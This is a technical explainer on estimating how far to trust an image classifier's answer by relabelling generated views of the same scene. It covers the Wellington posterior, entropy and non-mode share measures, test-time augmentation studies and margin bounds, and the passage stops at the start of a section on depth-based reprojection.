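# Generating alternative scenes to estimate uncertainty in image classifiers

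## Why a classifier's single answer does not show how sure to be

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, such as "cat", "golf ball" or "fire engine". Generating alternative scenes is a way to estimate how far to trust its answer. Other software uses the original picture to generate more pictures of the same place and objects as they could have appeared, for example, from a step to the left or under a dimmer lamp. The classifier labels all of them, and the more the labels disagree, the less reason there is to trust the original answer. Tsuei, Golatkar and Soatto (2021) formalized the idea in *Scene Uncertainty and the Wellington Posterior of Deterministic Image Classifiers*. Other researchers had already noticed the underlying problem in videos, where a classifier's answer can change from one frame to the next.

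### From pixels to a label

Most image classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic whose constants, called weights, come from training on labelled examples. A colour picture 224 pixels on a side, a common input size, enters the network as 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, one each for the red, green and blue at every pixel. The network transforms these numbers layer by layer and ends with one number per category, called a logit, which can be any real number.

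The softmax function turns the logits into positive scores that sum to one. If the logits are z₁, …, z_K for K categories, the score of category k is

s_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

and the label is the category with the highest score. Suppose the logits are 2 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "fox". The scores come out at 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the answer is "cat". It is tempting to read the 0.67 as a 67% chance that the answer is right, but nothing in the formula supports that. Halve all three logits and the label is still "cat", with a score of 0.51. Double them and the score is 0.87. The top score depends on the overall scale of the logits, and the label does not.

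After training, the weights stay fixed, so the same picture goes through the same arithmetic and gets the same label, right or wrong. In *Looks the Same, Answers Differently*, Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026) repeated one complete run of an open model under controlled conditions, and all 1,040 outputs were identical. Chatbot-style models that accept pictures can choose their words partly at random, so repeated answers may differ, but that variation comes from the word choice. A person who hears "are you sure?" takes a second look or, as Tsuei and colleagues add, captures a new image, whereas running the network again on the old image does neither.

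### Uncertainty with respect to what

A classifier always gives the same answer to the same picture, so a statement about its uncertainty has to be based on something else that varies. Tsuei and colleagues group the existing methods by what varies.

Calibration is measured on a test set. A classifier is calibrated if 80% of the pictures that it scores at 80% are labeled correctly, and likewise for every other score. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups the test pictures into bins by score and averages the gap between each bin's average score and its share of correct labels, giving more weight to fuller bins. Raw softmax scores from modern networks tend to be poorly calibrated because they are too high. A common fix, temperature scaling, divides all the logits by one constant. This is the same rescaling as in the cat example, so it changes the scores but not the labels.

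Temperature scaling does not always work. In *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024) tested 84 CLIP models, which learn to match pictures with captions and can then sort pictures into categories described only in words. They also tested 44 versions trained further on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The further training raised the calibration error. Temperature scaling brought it back down for two training methods, but models from a third stayed overconfident.

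Even perfect calibration only describes a classifier's scores across a group of pictures. A classifier that is right on 80% of a test set and gives every picture a score of 80% is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help identify the 20% it gets wrong.

Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more training data would reduce it. Researchers usually treat it as uncertainty about the network's weights. Many settings of the weights fit the training examples about equally well, so one can vary the weights and check whether the predicted label changes. The full calculation takes too much computation for large networks. Practical substitutes are to train several networks separately and compare them (a deep ensemble), or to switch off random parts of one network on each run (Monte Carlo dropout). Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the process that produced the data,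 which no amount of training removes. In image classification, the methods that estimate it have considered only camera noise, the small errors in pixel values that would differ in another exposure.

Neither approach tests whether the label would change if the camera moved. Five separately trained networks could all label a photograph of a cat from an unlucky angle "dog", and could still do so after a little noise is added to the pixels, but a photograph taken from half a metre to the side might change their labels.

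### The scene behind the picture

Tsuei and colleagues put the point bluntly: an image contains pixels, and the cat is in the scene. The scene is the physical (or simulated) arrangement of objects that a picture shows. Nuisance variation covers the changes in viewpoint, light, occlusion or sensor noise that alter the picture but not the correct label. They write the relation as

x = h(g, S) + n

where S is the scene, g the nuisance conditions, n a small residue of noise and x the resulting picture. The function h stands for image formation, and one can think of it as a graphics engine that renders S under conditions g. The correct label depends on S alone.

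A cat's pose, colour and shape belong to the scene because they would not exist without the cat. The lamplight would exist without it, so it counts as a nuisance. Lighting and label can still be correlated in a collection of photographs, since cats appear indoors more often than on beaches, but a good classifier should recognise a cat on a beach too. How sure to be about one picture then depends on what labels the classifier would have returned under other conditions g, with the scene S held fixed. Tsuei and colleagues call the distribution of those labels the Wellington posterior.

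Nobody can recover S from one picture. In a simple camera with focal length f, a point at sideways position X, height Y and distance Z lands on the picture at (fX/Z, fY/Z). Multiplying X, Y and Z by the same number leaves the point in the same spot, so a doll's house close by and a real house far away can produce the same image. A pixel shows the direction from which light arrived but not how far it travelled. A person standing in a room can therefore look the same as a person standing before a large photograph of a room. Moving the camera would be the only way to tell these scenes apart, because only real furniture would shift against the wall behind it. Tsuei and colleagues cite a film that used this ambiguity, *The Lord of the Rings*, where projection made adult-sized actors look as short as children. Infinitely many scenes fit any picture, so a method that generates other views has to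 choose among them using what it has learned from scenes elsewhere.

### How often the answer changes

This matters in practice only if a classifier's answers vary across pictures of the same scene. Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019) tested this with video in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* They took a random frame from each clip in two collections, plus up to ten frames on either side, or about 0.3 seconds in each direction. Four expert annotators reviewed 71,660 pairs of frames and discarded those with a wrong label or with significant motion, blur or change of background. This left 57,897 images in 3,139 sets of nearly identical frames.

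Shankar and colleagues ran 45 classifiers and compared accuracy on the starting frame with accuracy on the worst frame in each set of about twenty, so one wrong frame made the whole set count as an error. The median drop was 16 points on one dataset and 10 on the other, and the best models still lost 14 and 8. This is a severe test. An earlier, less stringent evaluation, which they cite, put the loss for the best classifiers at about 3%. Classifiers are therefore much more reliable on a typical neighbouring frame than on the worst one, but sets with at least one misclassified frame are common. Careless data do not explain the drop, since the human review reduced it by less than two points for a representative model.

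These results are for networks from 2019, and the gap was narrower two years later. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, reports results under the same worst-frame scoring. Using only category names, CLIP's accuracy fell from 95.3% to 89.2% on the first video set and from 95.2% to 88.5% on the second. A classifier trained on the same network's features with ImageNet labels fell further on the first set, from 89.1% to 77.2%.

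Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, tested how classifiers respond when an image shifts by a single pixel. They cropped a slightly larger photograph at different positions, so that a column of pixels left at one edge and a new one entered at the other, as if the camera had turned slightly. With DINOv2, a network trained on a large collection of unlabelled pictures, a random one-pixel shift changed the label on 2.4% of images and the worst one-pixel shift changed it on about 6.5%. For an open version of CLIP, the figures were 5.6% and about 15%. The paper also reports a figure of 40%, but this is how often the shift changed which other picture most closely matched the network's internal description, not how often it changed the label.

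Much of the measurement since then concerns vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and return text. Such a model works as a classifier when the question offers fixed options. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) give the example of asking whether a photograph contains two monarch butterflies. Shifting the photograph by two pixels changed one model's answer from "yes" to "no". They shifted pictures sideways by up to 16 pixels and moved the strip pushed off one edge to the opposite edge, which no camera does. Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) applied similar shifts in *Same Answer, Different Representations*. Jung and colleagues instead made pictures brighter or darker by about half a photographic stop, fifteen times per picture, and asked science questions that need several steps of reasoning.

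| Model | Change | Single changes that altered the answer | Pictures where at least one did | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | sideways shift | 8% | 19% | Rosenfeld and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | sideways shift | 7% | 17% | Rosenfeld and colleagues |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | shift | 6.2% | 16.8% | Wani and colleagues |
| GPT-5.5 | exposure | – | 9.6% | Jung and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | exposure | – | 21.7% | Jung and colleagues |
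| Qwen3-VL-8B | exposure | – | 47.6% | Jung and colleagues |
| Gemma-3-12B | exposure | – | 62.4% | Jung and colleagues |

The three studies used different questions and numbers of tries, so the rows cannot be used to rank models across studies. Jung and colleagues used deterministic settings where a model offered them, but they do not report how often GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 change their answers when rerun on unaltered pictures. Some of these two models' changed answers may therefore be unrelated to the exposure.

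The changed answers are concentrated on certain pictures. Rosenfeld and colleagues tried eight sideways shifts per picture, and GPT-4o's answer changed on 8% of the shifts. If those changes had fallen at random, about half of all pictures would have had at least one, but only 19% did. Different models also tend to change their answers on the same pictures. Of the 41 pictures on which GPT-5.5's answer changed, Qwen3-VL-8B's answer also changed on 31. An uncertainty estimate for a single picture can therefore reflect real differences between pictures.

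A classifier's average accuracy hides many of these changes in its answers. In the tests by Wani and colleagues, shifts turned 694 right answers wrong and 618 wrong answers right, so the two effects nearly cancel out in the average. People also can't judge by eye which image changes will matter. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) found that most mild alterations lowered open models' accuracy on a test of visual perception by one point or less. But a mild "glass blur", which distorts the picture locally, lowered it by 8.1 points on average, while heavy darkening lowered it by only 1.6.

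Researchers disagree on whether larger models give more consistent answers when a picture is altered. *Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations* (2025) reports that, within any one architecture, larger models were more consistent when objects changed position, size or orientation. Wani and colleagues found that larger models were at least as sensitive as smaller ones. Jung and colleagues tested only four models and found that those with higher accuracy on unaltered pictures changed their answers less often, but they saw no pattern by model size. This evidence gives little reason to trust a particular answer because it came from a larger model.

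A real change of viewpoint is a bigger disturbance than any of these, and the recent evidence on it is less direct. In *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis*, Lilova, Bibo and colleagues (2025) tested seven encoders, networks that turn a picture into a numerical description other programs can use. The task was segmentation, or naming the object at every pixel, by comparing the picture with stored views of similar objects. When the stored views came from only one angle, segmentation got worse for all seven encoders as the camera turned away from it, most steeply at the start. DINOv3 declined least, with an overlap score of 0.77, compared with 0.81 when it had four reference angles. The weakest encoder fell from 0.67 to 0.46.

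Other tasks give similar results. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024) found some instability in every encoder it covered, and CLIP did worse than some others at "accidental" viewpoints, where an object's parts line up in a way that disguises its shape. *Understanding Temporal Semantic Stability in Open-Vocabulary UAV Perception through Metric 3D Fusion* (2026) found that 26% of matched points in drone footage changed label between sampled frames, even after correction for the drone's motion. In *PROGRESSLM* (2026), GPT-5's error in judging task progress rose from 14.6 to 20.5 across camera views. In *Homeward* (2026), a robot-control model succeeded in 62.5% of trials with shifted cameras but only 22.0% under the largest shifts. None of these figures measures how often the label for a whole image changes with viewpoint.

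The evidence is mixed on whether a classifier's own confidence score can identify the pictures whose answers would change if they were altered. If it could, generating new pictures would be unnecessary. For one model that gave short answers, Rosenfeld and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.76 between confidence and stability under visual changes. In the longer reasoning tasks of Jung and colleagues, the model's margin between its two likeliest next words on the original picture barely predicted whether an altered picture would change the answer. Stability is also related to correctness. In Rosenfeld and colleagues' tests, accuracy was 88% on visually stable pictures and 79% overall. They also trained a simple predictor on the stability of small open models to estimate when Gemini 2.0 Flash was right. At 92% precision, it identified 40% of the correct answers, compared with 21% using Gemini's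 own confidence. The visual changes behind those results were shifts, crops, rescalings, rotations and overlaid text, all of which treat the scene as flat.

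## Defining uncertainty over other pictures of the same scene

The definition by Tsuei and colleagues is not limited to such flat changes, and also covers a step to the left or a passing cloud. They write the path from the world to the classifier's answer as a chain:

k → S → x → y → k̂

Here k is the correct label, S the scene, x the picture, y the vector of logits and k̂ ("k-hat") the classifier's predicted label. Each depends on the one before it. Many scenes contain a cat, so the label "cat" doesn't determine the scene, and one scene can likewise produce endless pictures. The picture, however, fully determines the logits, which determine the predicted label.

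The Wellington posterior covers only the variation in how the scene S produces the image x. It excludes differences between cats, because the picture shows one particular cat.

### Counting labels over sampled views

The image model x = h(g, S) + n turns this into a procedure. Take a scene S and draw T sets of nuisance conditions, g₁ to g_T, from some distribution p(g). Render a picture x_t under each set, run the classifier on all of them and count the labels. For any label j,

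P(k̂ = j | S) ≈ (number of views labelled j) / T

The exact probability of a label is an integral over all possible conditions, each weighted by how likely it is under p(g), and the count approximates it from a sample of them. (The "arg min" in the paper's formula must be a mistake for "arg max", since the label is the category with the highest logit.) The Wellington posterior is the full list of these probabilities, one for each label.

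The name refers to the Duke of Wellington, the British general who defeated Napoleon at Waterloo. According to *Quotes of the Duke of Wellington*, an online collection, he described the business of war and of life as working out what you don't know from what you do, and called this "guessing what was at the other side of the hill". An 1884 review, The Spectator's *The Croker Papers*, retells his example. Before the battle of Assye in India he needed to cross a river, but his informants knew of no ford. He saw a village on each bank, reasoned that people would not build villages opposite each other without some way across, marched his army to the water and found a passage. Tsuei and colleagues have the same kind of inference in mind. A computer cannot see the hidden part of a scene, so it has to guess based on training with pictures of other scenes.

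In Bayesian statistics, "posterior" normally means the probabilities of the possible truths given the evidence. The Wellington posterior instead gives probabilities for the classifier's answers.

### Four measures of disagreement

A list of probabilities is hard to compare across thousands of pictures, so Tsuei and colleagues summarize the views in four numbers. Two of them use the network's output before it becomes a label. Logit spread measures how much the logit vectors vary across views, and softmax spread does the same for the softmax scores. In one analysis of real video, they chose a single picture as the starting point, called the anchor image. They measured the distance between its softmax vector and that of every other frame, then computed the mean and standard deviation of those distances.

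The spread in logits between views can be large even when the label stays the same, and small when the label changes. Suppose a three-way classifier returns the logits (10, 0, 0) for one view and (20, 0, 0) for another. The two vectors are 10 units apart, but both views get the first label with a softmax score above 0.999. If the logits are instead (0.1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.1, 0), the distance is only 0.14, but the label changes.

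The other two measures use the labels alone. The non-mode share is the fraction of views whose label differs from the one predicted most often. Scene entropy is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p_K ln p_K)

where p_j is the share of views labelled j, and a label that never occurs contributes nothing. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Suppose 20 views of a scene come back as "cat" 16 times, "dog" three times and "fox" once. The non-mode share is 4/20 = 0.20. The entropy is 0.80 × 0.223 + 0.15 × 1.897 + 0.05 × 2.996, or about 0.61 nats.

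| Labels over 20 views | Non-mode share | Scene entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| cat 20 | 0 | 0 |
| cat 16, dog 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| cat 16, dog 3, fox 1 | 0.20 | 0.61 |
| cat 16, four other labels once each | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| dog 16, cat 3, fox 1 | 0.20 | 0.61 |

Entropy rises when the views outside the most common label are spread over more labels, but the non-mode share does not. Neither number shows which label is most common, as the last row illustrates. Tsuei and colleagues point out that estimating scene entropy is easier than estimating the whole posterior, since different distributions can have the same entropy. Both numbers also ignore the label of the anchor image. If the classifier called the anchor "dog" and then called 16 of the 20 views "cat", three "dog" and one something else, the non-mode share would still be 0.20, although 17 of the 20 labels differ from the anchor's.

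The maximum entropy for K categories is ln K, and Tsuei and colleagues sometimes divide by it to get a value between zero and one. The 0.61 nats then become 0.56 with three categories but 0.09 with a thousand, so normalized values are hard to compare between classifiers with different category lists.

Which measure to use depends on the decision. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) defines uncertainty as the loss a person should expect after making the best choice available on their current beliefs. This expected loss is the variance if the loss is squared error, and the entropy if the task is to state a probability for every outcome with a logarithmic penalty. The same reasoning covers the non-mode share. Someone who has to name the label of the next view, and loses one point for a wrong guess, should say "cat" and expect to lose 0.20 points. The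 non-mode share therefore suits a choice between accepting and rejecting the most common label, while entropy suits a system that passes on probabilities for all the labels.

With only 20 views, the standard error on that 0.20 is about 0.09 if the views are independent. If a classifier gives a different answer on one view in ten, a sample of 20 has a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of showing no disagreement. More views would reduce this error, but not the error from sampling too narrow a range of conditions. Tsuei and colleagues say they cannot tell whether their sampled views reveal every way the answers can vary.

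### Disagreement within a scene and doubt about the scene

In the formula, S is one definite scene, but one picture is never enough to recover it. Tsuei and colleagues write S(x) for a scene that goes with picture x, which they describe in one place as one of the infinitely many scenes that could have produced x and in another as the scene that x portrays. This conflates two reasons why labels may vary. The classifier may be unstable over views of a single scene, or the views may come from different candidate scenes.

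Suppose a photograph appears to show a cat on a sofa, and two scenes could have produced it. Scene A contains a real cat. Scene B contains a cushion with a life-size cat printed on it, which looks identical from the original camera position. The two scenes are equally likely, and software renders ten views of each. The classifier answers "cat" for all ten views of A. For B it answers "cat" five times and "cushion" in the five views where the camera has moved far enough to show the cushion's edge. The pooled views give 15 answers of "cat" and five of "cushion", with an entropy of 0.562 nats.

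That number divides exactly into a part from within the scenes and a part from the difference between them. Let π_s be the probability that s is the real scene, p_s(j) the share of label j over views of s, and p(j) the pooled share, which is the average of p_s(j) over scenes with weights π_s. For any scene and label,

−ln p(j) = −ln p_s(j) + ln [p_s(j) / p(j)]

because the two terms in p_s(j) cancel. Now average both sides over scenes and labels, in proportion to how often each combination occurs. The left side becomes the pooled entropy. The first term on the right becomes the mean of the within-scene entropies, and the second becomes the mutual information between label and scene:

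pooled entropy = mean within-scene entropy + mutual information

Mutual information is the average amount by which learning the real scene would reduce the uncertainty about the label. It is never negative, and it is zero only when every candidate scene gives the same mix of labels.

In the example, scene A has an entropy of zero and scene B, which is split evenly, has an entropy of ln 2 = 0.693, so the mean entropy is 0.347. The mutual information, computed separately, is the average of one term from each scene. Scene A's term is ln (1/0.75) = 0.288. Scene B's is half of ln (0.5/0.75) plus half of ln (0.5/0.25), which is 0.144, so the mutual information is 0.216. The sum 0.347 + 0.216 matches the pooled entropy of 0.562 apart from rounding.

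The same pooled count can come from different kinds of uncertainty. If each of two candidate scenes gave 15 "cat" answers and five "cushion" answers, all 0.562 nats would come from variation within the scenes. If there were four equally likely candidates, and three always gave "cat" while the fourth always gave "cushion", all of it would come from doubt about which scene is real. A depth sensor or a second photograph could settle the doubt in the four-scene case, but it would not help in the two-scene case, because the classifier's answers vary just as much whichever candidate is real.

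Disagreement between candidates is not necessarily a fault in the classifier. The correct label depends on the scene, so a classifier that changes its answer between candidates may be right both times. For example, "cushion" is arguably a correct label for a cushion with a cat on it.

The identity is old, and *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) calls it a trivial result of information theory. It is usually applied to uncertainty about a network's weights, with the members of an ensemble in place of the candidate scenes. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) explains how to calculate this uncertainty by subtracting the average entropy of the members' predictions from the entropy of their averaged prediction.

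Variance can be split in the same way. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) gives the law of total variance, under which the total variance equals the mean variance within groups plus the variance of the group means. This rule applies to logits too. Suppose the "cat" logit exceeds the "cushion" logit by 3 and 5 in two views of scene A, and by −2 and 2 in two views of scene B. The variance of all four numbers is 6.5, of which 2.5 is the average variance within a scene and 4 is the variance of the scene averages, 4 and 0.

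The non-mode share is less helpful here. In the cushion example, it is zero for A, 0.5 for B and 0.25 for the pooled views. The pooled figure equals the average of A and B, so comparing it with that average would suggest no difference between the scenes. The two figures differ only when the most common label differs between candidates.

The split is only as reliable as the list of candidate scenes and the probabilities assigned to them. If the real cat is nine times as likely as the cushion, the pooled entropy falls from 0.562 to 0.199 nats and the mutual information from 0.216 to 0.129, without any change in the classifier. If the software generates only one scene, the mutual information is always zero, however ambiguous the photograph. Bickford Smith and colleagues make a similar criticism of how researchers apply the identity to network weights. The identity is exact, but they show that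 its terms can be poor estimates of how much uncertainty more data would remove.

### Why a stable answer can be wrong

Neither the non-mode share nor the scene entropy uses the correct label, so neither can detect a consistent mistake. A classifier that labels a fire engine "bus" in every view scores zero on both. Scene entropy can also be high when the classifier's most common answer is right. A classifier that answers "cat" in 11 views of a cat and "dog" in nine has an entropy of 0.69 nats, close to the maximum for two labels.

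Disagreement between views sets a minimum for the classifier's error rate. By definition, nuisance variation cannot alter the correct label, so all views of one scene have the same correct label, and the classifier is right on the most views if that label is the most common one. The error rate over the views is therefore at least the non-mode share, which is the fraction of views given any other label. With 16 views labelled "cat", three "dog" and one "fox", the classifier made four mistakes if the animal is a cat, 17 if it is a dog, 19 if it is a fox and 20 if it is anything else, so the error rate is between 20% and 100%. When all 20 views agree, the same argument only places the error rate between 0% and 100%.

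This lower bound requires every view to show the same scene, because the correct label may differ between candidates, as it does for the cat and the cushion. Each view also has to leave the object recognizable. If a generated picture hides the cat behind a curtain, "curtain" is a reasonable answer.

The Wellington posterior is easy to confuse with several other probabilities that researchers report for classifiers.

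| Quantity | What varies | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of an answer, given the picture | nothing | always 0 or 1 for a deterministic classifier |
| Probability of the answer "cat", given a cat | scenes that contain cats | how well the classifier recognizes cats in general |
| Calibration at a score of 80% | test pictures with that score | how many of those pictures have the right label |
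| Wellington posterior for "cat" | views of one scene | how often the classifier would answer "cat" for this scene |

A Wellington posterior of 0.80 for "cat" therefore does not mean an 80% chance that the animal is a cat. One could collect many labelled pictures with a value of 0.80, check how many show cats, and adjust the values to match, but this would be a separate calibration step that needs correct labels. Bickford Smith and colleagues argue more generally that a model's uncertainty is separate from its performance and is not by itself a reliable sign of whether to trust the model. They say that judging this requires some outside check. Consistent with this, some of the visually stable answers in tests by Rosenfeld and colleagues were wrong.

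Tsuei and colleagues justify measuring stability by appealing to intuition. If a classifier labels a picture "cat" but would have labeled one taken a moment earlier or later "dog", most people would trust the first label less than if both had been "cat". A general error rate doesn't show whether a particular label is dependable, since a classifier might do badly on cats overall and still be dependable for the one in front of the camera. The count is also practical because it needs no correct labels. A system can compute it for a new, unannotated picture, for example to decide whether to send that picture to a human annotator.

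### The choices behind an estimate

Besides the picture itself, the calculation uses training pictures of other scenes and the designer's choice of nuisance conditions. Tsuei and colleagues point to these extra inputs to answer an objection they raise themselves, that no calculation on a picture can yield more information about the scene than the picture contains. The objection rests on a theorem called the data processing inequality. Their answer is sound, but it also means that any error in the extra inputs carries over to the estimate. If similar pictures in the training set mostly came from scenes unlike the present one, the generated views will be wrong in the same direction.

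The designer has to choose the nuisance distribution p(g), and that choice can decide the result. For example, a classifier might recognize a certain cat until the camera has turned 20 degrees around it, then answer "dog" from there on. If the views are spread evenly over turns of up to 20 degrees, the non-mode share is zero. It rises to 0.20 for turns of up to 25 degrees and 0.50 for turns of up to 40 degrees, even though the cat, the anchor image and the classifier are the same. Which value is correct depends on where the camera could plausibly have been, which differs between a hand-held phone and a fixed camera above a door.

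Tsuei and colleagues' baseline, test-time augmentation, shows how specific such choices are. It classifies several altered copies of the input. To make each copy, they mirror the picture with probability one half, shift it by up to 20% of its size in each direction, rescale it by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2, and rotate it by up to 20 degrees. These settings are sensible, but they are not based on measurements of how cameras move. Mirroring doesn't correspond to any camera movement, since it would reverse any lettering in the scene.

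The assumption remains even when no new pictures are generated. A network's first layer multiplies pixel values by weights, so a small change in the weights can have much the same effect as a small change in the picture. Tsuei and colleagues use this by approximating the network as linear around its trained weights. They treat the weights as random, with a bell-shaped distribution, and calculate the mean and covariance of the logits directly. The probability of label j is then the probability that its logit is highest. For K categories, this takes 2K forward and K backward passes per picture, but no rendering. The covariance of the weights takes the place of the nuisance distribution. They estimated it from an ensemble of 20 networks trained on different subsets of the data, not from changes in viewpoint or light. Tsuei and colleagues concede that such small changes in the weights almost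 guarantee that the estimate will miss part of the true range of answers.

Tsuei and colleagues count as a scene anything that can generate the anchor image and other pictures indistinguishable from real ones. The scene can be physical or stored in a computer's memory, because the classifier only receives pictures. Reproducing the anchor is a weak test, since a flat board with the photograph pasted on it does so perfectly. Test-time augmentation implicitly treats the scene as such a board. The board has no depth, so moving the camera never shifts the foreground against the background or reveals a hidden surface.

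## From a flat picture to a depth map: moving the camera

The flat board is the cheapest scene model because it needs no information about the scene. Software moves the pixel at position (u, v) to

u′ = au + bv + c and v′ = du + ev + g

with the same six constants for the whole picture. If a = e = 1 and b = d = 0, the picture shifts by c pixels sideways and g pixels vertically. Larger values of a and e enlarge it, and filling a, b, d and e with the sines and cosines of an angle rotates it. Contrast changes apply a similar rule to brightness, so that a pixel value p becomes αp + β. Tsuei and colleagues mention that one can also paste small objects into the picture to imitate something that blocks the view.

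### Averaging over altered copies

Test-time augmentation applies N random changes of this kind, T₁ to T_N, to a picture x. In its usual form it then averages the softmax scores for each category k:

average score of k = [s_k(T₁(x)) + … + s_k(T_N(x))] / N

Most users want a better answer from this average, whereas the Wellington posterior counts the labels of the individual copies. In *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better*, Medeiros (2026) explains that averaging assumes the classifier's mean output over the altered copies should roughly equal its output on the original. Label counts are also less reliable when this assumption fails. A classifier that has never seen a tilted picture may give different labels to the tilted copies whatever the scene contains, and the disagreement then shows only that tilting is unfamiliar.

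*Can One-Shot Test-Time Data Augmentation Help with Generalization?* (2026) works out when averaging helps in the simplest case, with one altered copy and two labels, coded +1 and −1. The loss is a quarter of the squared difference between prediction and truth, so a wrong label costs 1. If the two views disagree, their average is 0 and costs ¼. Averaging changes the expected loss by

¼(E[f·y] − E[f_A·y]) + ⅛(E[f·f_A] − 1)

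where y is the correct label, f the answer on the original, f_A the answer on the copy and E the average over pictures. The left-hand term is the accuracy lost by using the copy, and the right-hand term rewards disagreement. The formula is easier to read as a count. Let q be the share of pictures on which only the original gets the right label, and r the share on which only the copy does. The change in loss is then (q − 3r)/4, so averaging helps if the copy corrects more than a third as many errors as it introduces. That is lenient because a tie costs so little. If a coin toss settled every tie, the change would be (q − r)/2, and the copy would have to correct more errors than it introduces.

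Medeiros found that this condition often fails. He tested four classifiers, trained on unaltered pictures, on three collections of medical pictures only 28 pixels on a side. For each test picture, he averaged over 50 copies with random flips, rotations of up to 15 degrees, crops, colour changes and blur. The table gives the percentage accuracy before and after averaging.

| Classifier | Colorectal tissue | Skin lesions | Blood cells |
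|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 51.3 → 46.0 | 67.3 → 66.9 | 74.7 → 67.1 |
| Small fully connected network | 50.4 → 49.9 | 68.4 → 68.4 | 79.5 → 70.7 |
| Small convolutional network | 88.1 → 59.6 | 75.7 → 73.2 | 94.5 → 79.8 |
| ResNet-18, a larger convolutional network | 87.0 → 55.4 | 74.2 → 75.8 | 95.7 → 85.7 |

Accuracy fell in 11 of the 12 cases, though in one by only 0.1 points. Using a single altered copy lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on tissue slides by up to 43 points, and averaging 50 copies recovered only about 11 of those points. If the errors had been random from copy to copy, averaging should have removed most of the errors.

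Medeiros mainly blames batch normalization, a step in both convolutional networks that rescales internal values using averages stored during training. Altered pictures have different averages, so the stored ones no longer fit. When he recomputed the averages on altered pictures, ResNet-18's loss of accuracy on blood cells, with ten copies and the original included, fell from 7.2 points to 1.3, but the loss on tissue slides grew. The two simpler classifiers have no batch normalization and still lost 8 to 9 points on blood cells, so it can't be the whole explanation. Turning a small, 28-pixel picture by 15 degrees also changes a large fraction of its pixel values, and Medeiros expects less damage at higher resolution.

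Averaging had mixed effects on calibration in these tests. It cut ResNet-18's expected calibration error on skin lesions from 0.196 to 0.039, but raised the small convolutional network's error on blood cells from 0.011 to 0.136.

Le, Paschali and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Calibration of Black-Box Radiology AI Using Test-Time Augmentation*, report better results on CT scans. They trained classifiers to detect blood clots in the lungs and bleeding in the skull, then treated them as black boxes that return only a probability. They made 18 altered copies of each scan by scaling, rotating, shearing, blurring, adding noise or discarding part of the scanner's data, each at three strengths. Their method uses labelled scans to learn a weight for each copy, then combines the weighted average of the copies' scores with the original score.

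| Method | Calibration error, lung clots | Calibration error, skull bleeding |
|---|---|---|
| Original scan only | 0.239 | 0.051 |
| Plain average over all copies | 0.161 | 0.058 |
| Highest score over all copies | 0.336 | 0.229 |
| Learned weights and mixing | 0.109 | 0.029 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.242 | 0.032 |

The learned weights made a large difference for lung clots. For bleeding, their advantage over temperature scaling was smaller than the variation between training runs. Both methods need labels, which came from 1,838 lung scans and 2,174 head scans. The copies did not make the classifiers better at telling sick patients from healthy ones, as measured by the AUC, the chance that a random scan with the disease scores higher than a random scan without it. For lung clots, the AUC was 0.651 without copies and 0.635 with one of the weighting methods.

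Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested whether altered copies of a picture help identify individual wrong answers. They altered each picture in six mild ways (rotation, brightness, noise, contrast, blur and JPEG compression) and scored it by how often the label stayed the same and how little the top softmax score changed. Across 201 evaluations, this stability score was on average worse than the original softmax score at detecting errors on clean pictures in every family of models. For pretrained convolutional networks the gap was 0.057 in AUC, and the stability score took 8 to 15 times as much computation.

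Their explanation starts from the margin, which is the gap between the two highest logits on the original picture. Let Δ be the vector of changes in the logits when the picture changes. For the label to change, the leading logit's fall and a rival's rise must together be at least as large as the margin. Two components of a vector of length ‖Δ‖ can add up to at most √2·‖Δ‖, so

margin ≤ √2·‖Δ‖

whenever the label changes. With logits of 2 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "fox", the margin is 1. The smallest change that produces a tie lowers "cat" by 0.5 and raises "dog" by 0.5. Its length is 0.71, and √2 × 0.71 = 1.

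Because the original picture already gives the margin, altered copies can reveal more about errors only if wrong answers come with larger logit changes than right answers at the same margin. Kalita and Singh found almost no such difference on clean pictures. At a fixed margin, the size of the change predicted errors with an AUC of 0.515, where 0.5 is guessing. Stability was more useful in two cases where the softmax score itself is misleading. It beat the margin on pictures corrupted by noise, and it separated deliberately manipulated pictures from clean ones with an AUC of 0.83, against 0.37 for the softmax score.

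The inequality can also replace the copies. Kalita and Singh compute √2·‖Δ‖ for the worst alteration of each picture in an unlabelled sample and find the threshold that only, say, 5% of the results exceed. They then certify any new picture whose margin is above that threshold. If a new picture comes from the same source as the sample, the chance that it is certified and still changes label under one of the six alterations is at most 5%. The bound held in all 84 runs.

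The inequality applies however the second picture was made, even if it is a photograph from another camera position. Depth-based views are therefore worth generating only if they disturb the logits of wrong answers more than those of right answers with the same margin. Kalita and Singh did not test any such views, but there is reason to expect a difference, because moving the camera changes a picture in ways that no transformation treating the scene as flat can reproduce.

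### Lifting the pixels into space

Depth-based reprojection gives every pixel its own distance. *A Single Image and Multimodality Is All You Need* (Javadi, Gau and colleagues, 2026) sets out the geometry for a simple camera with one focal length f, in pixels, and a picture centred at (c_x, c_y). The procedure has five steps.

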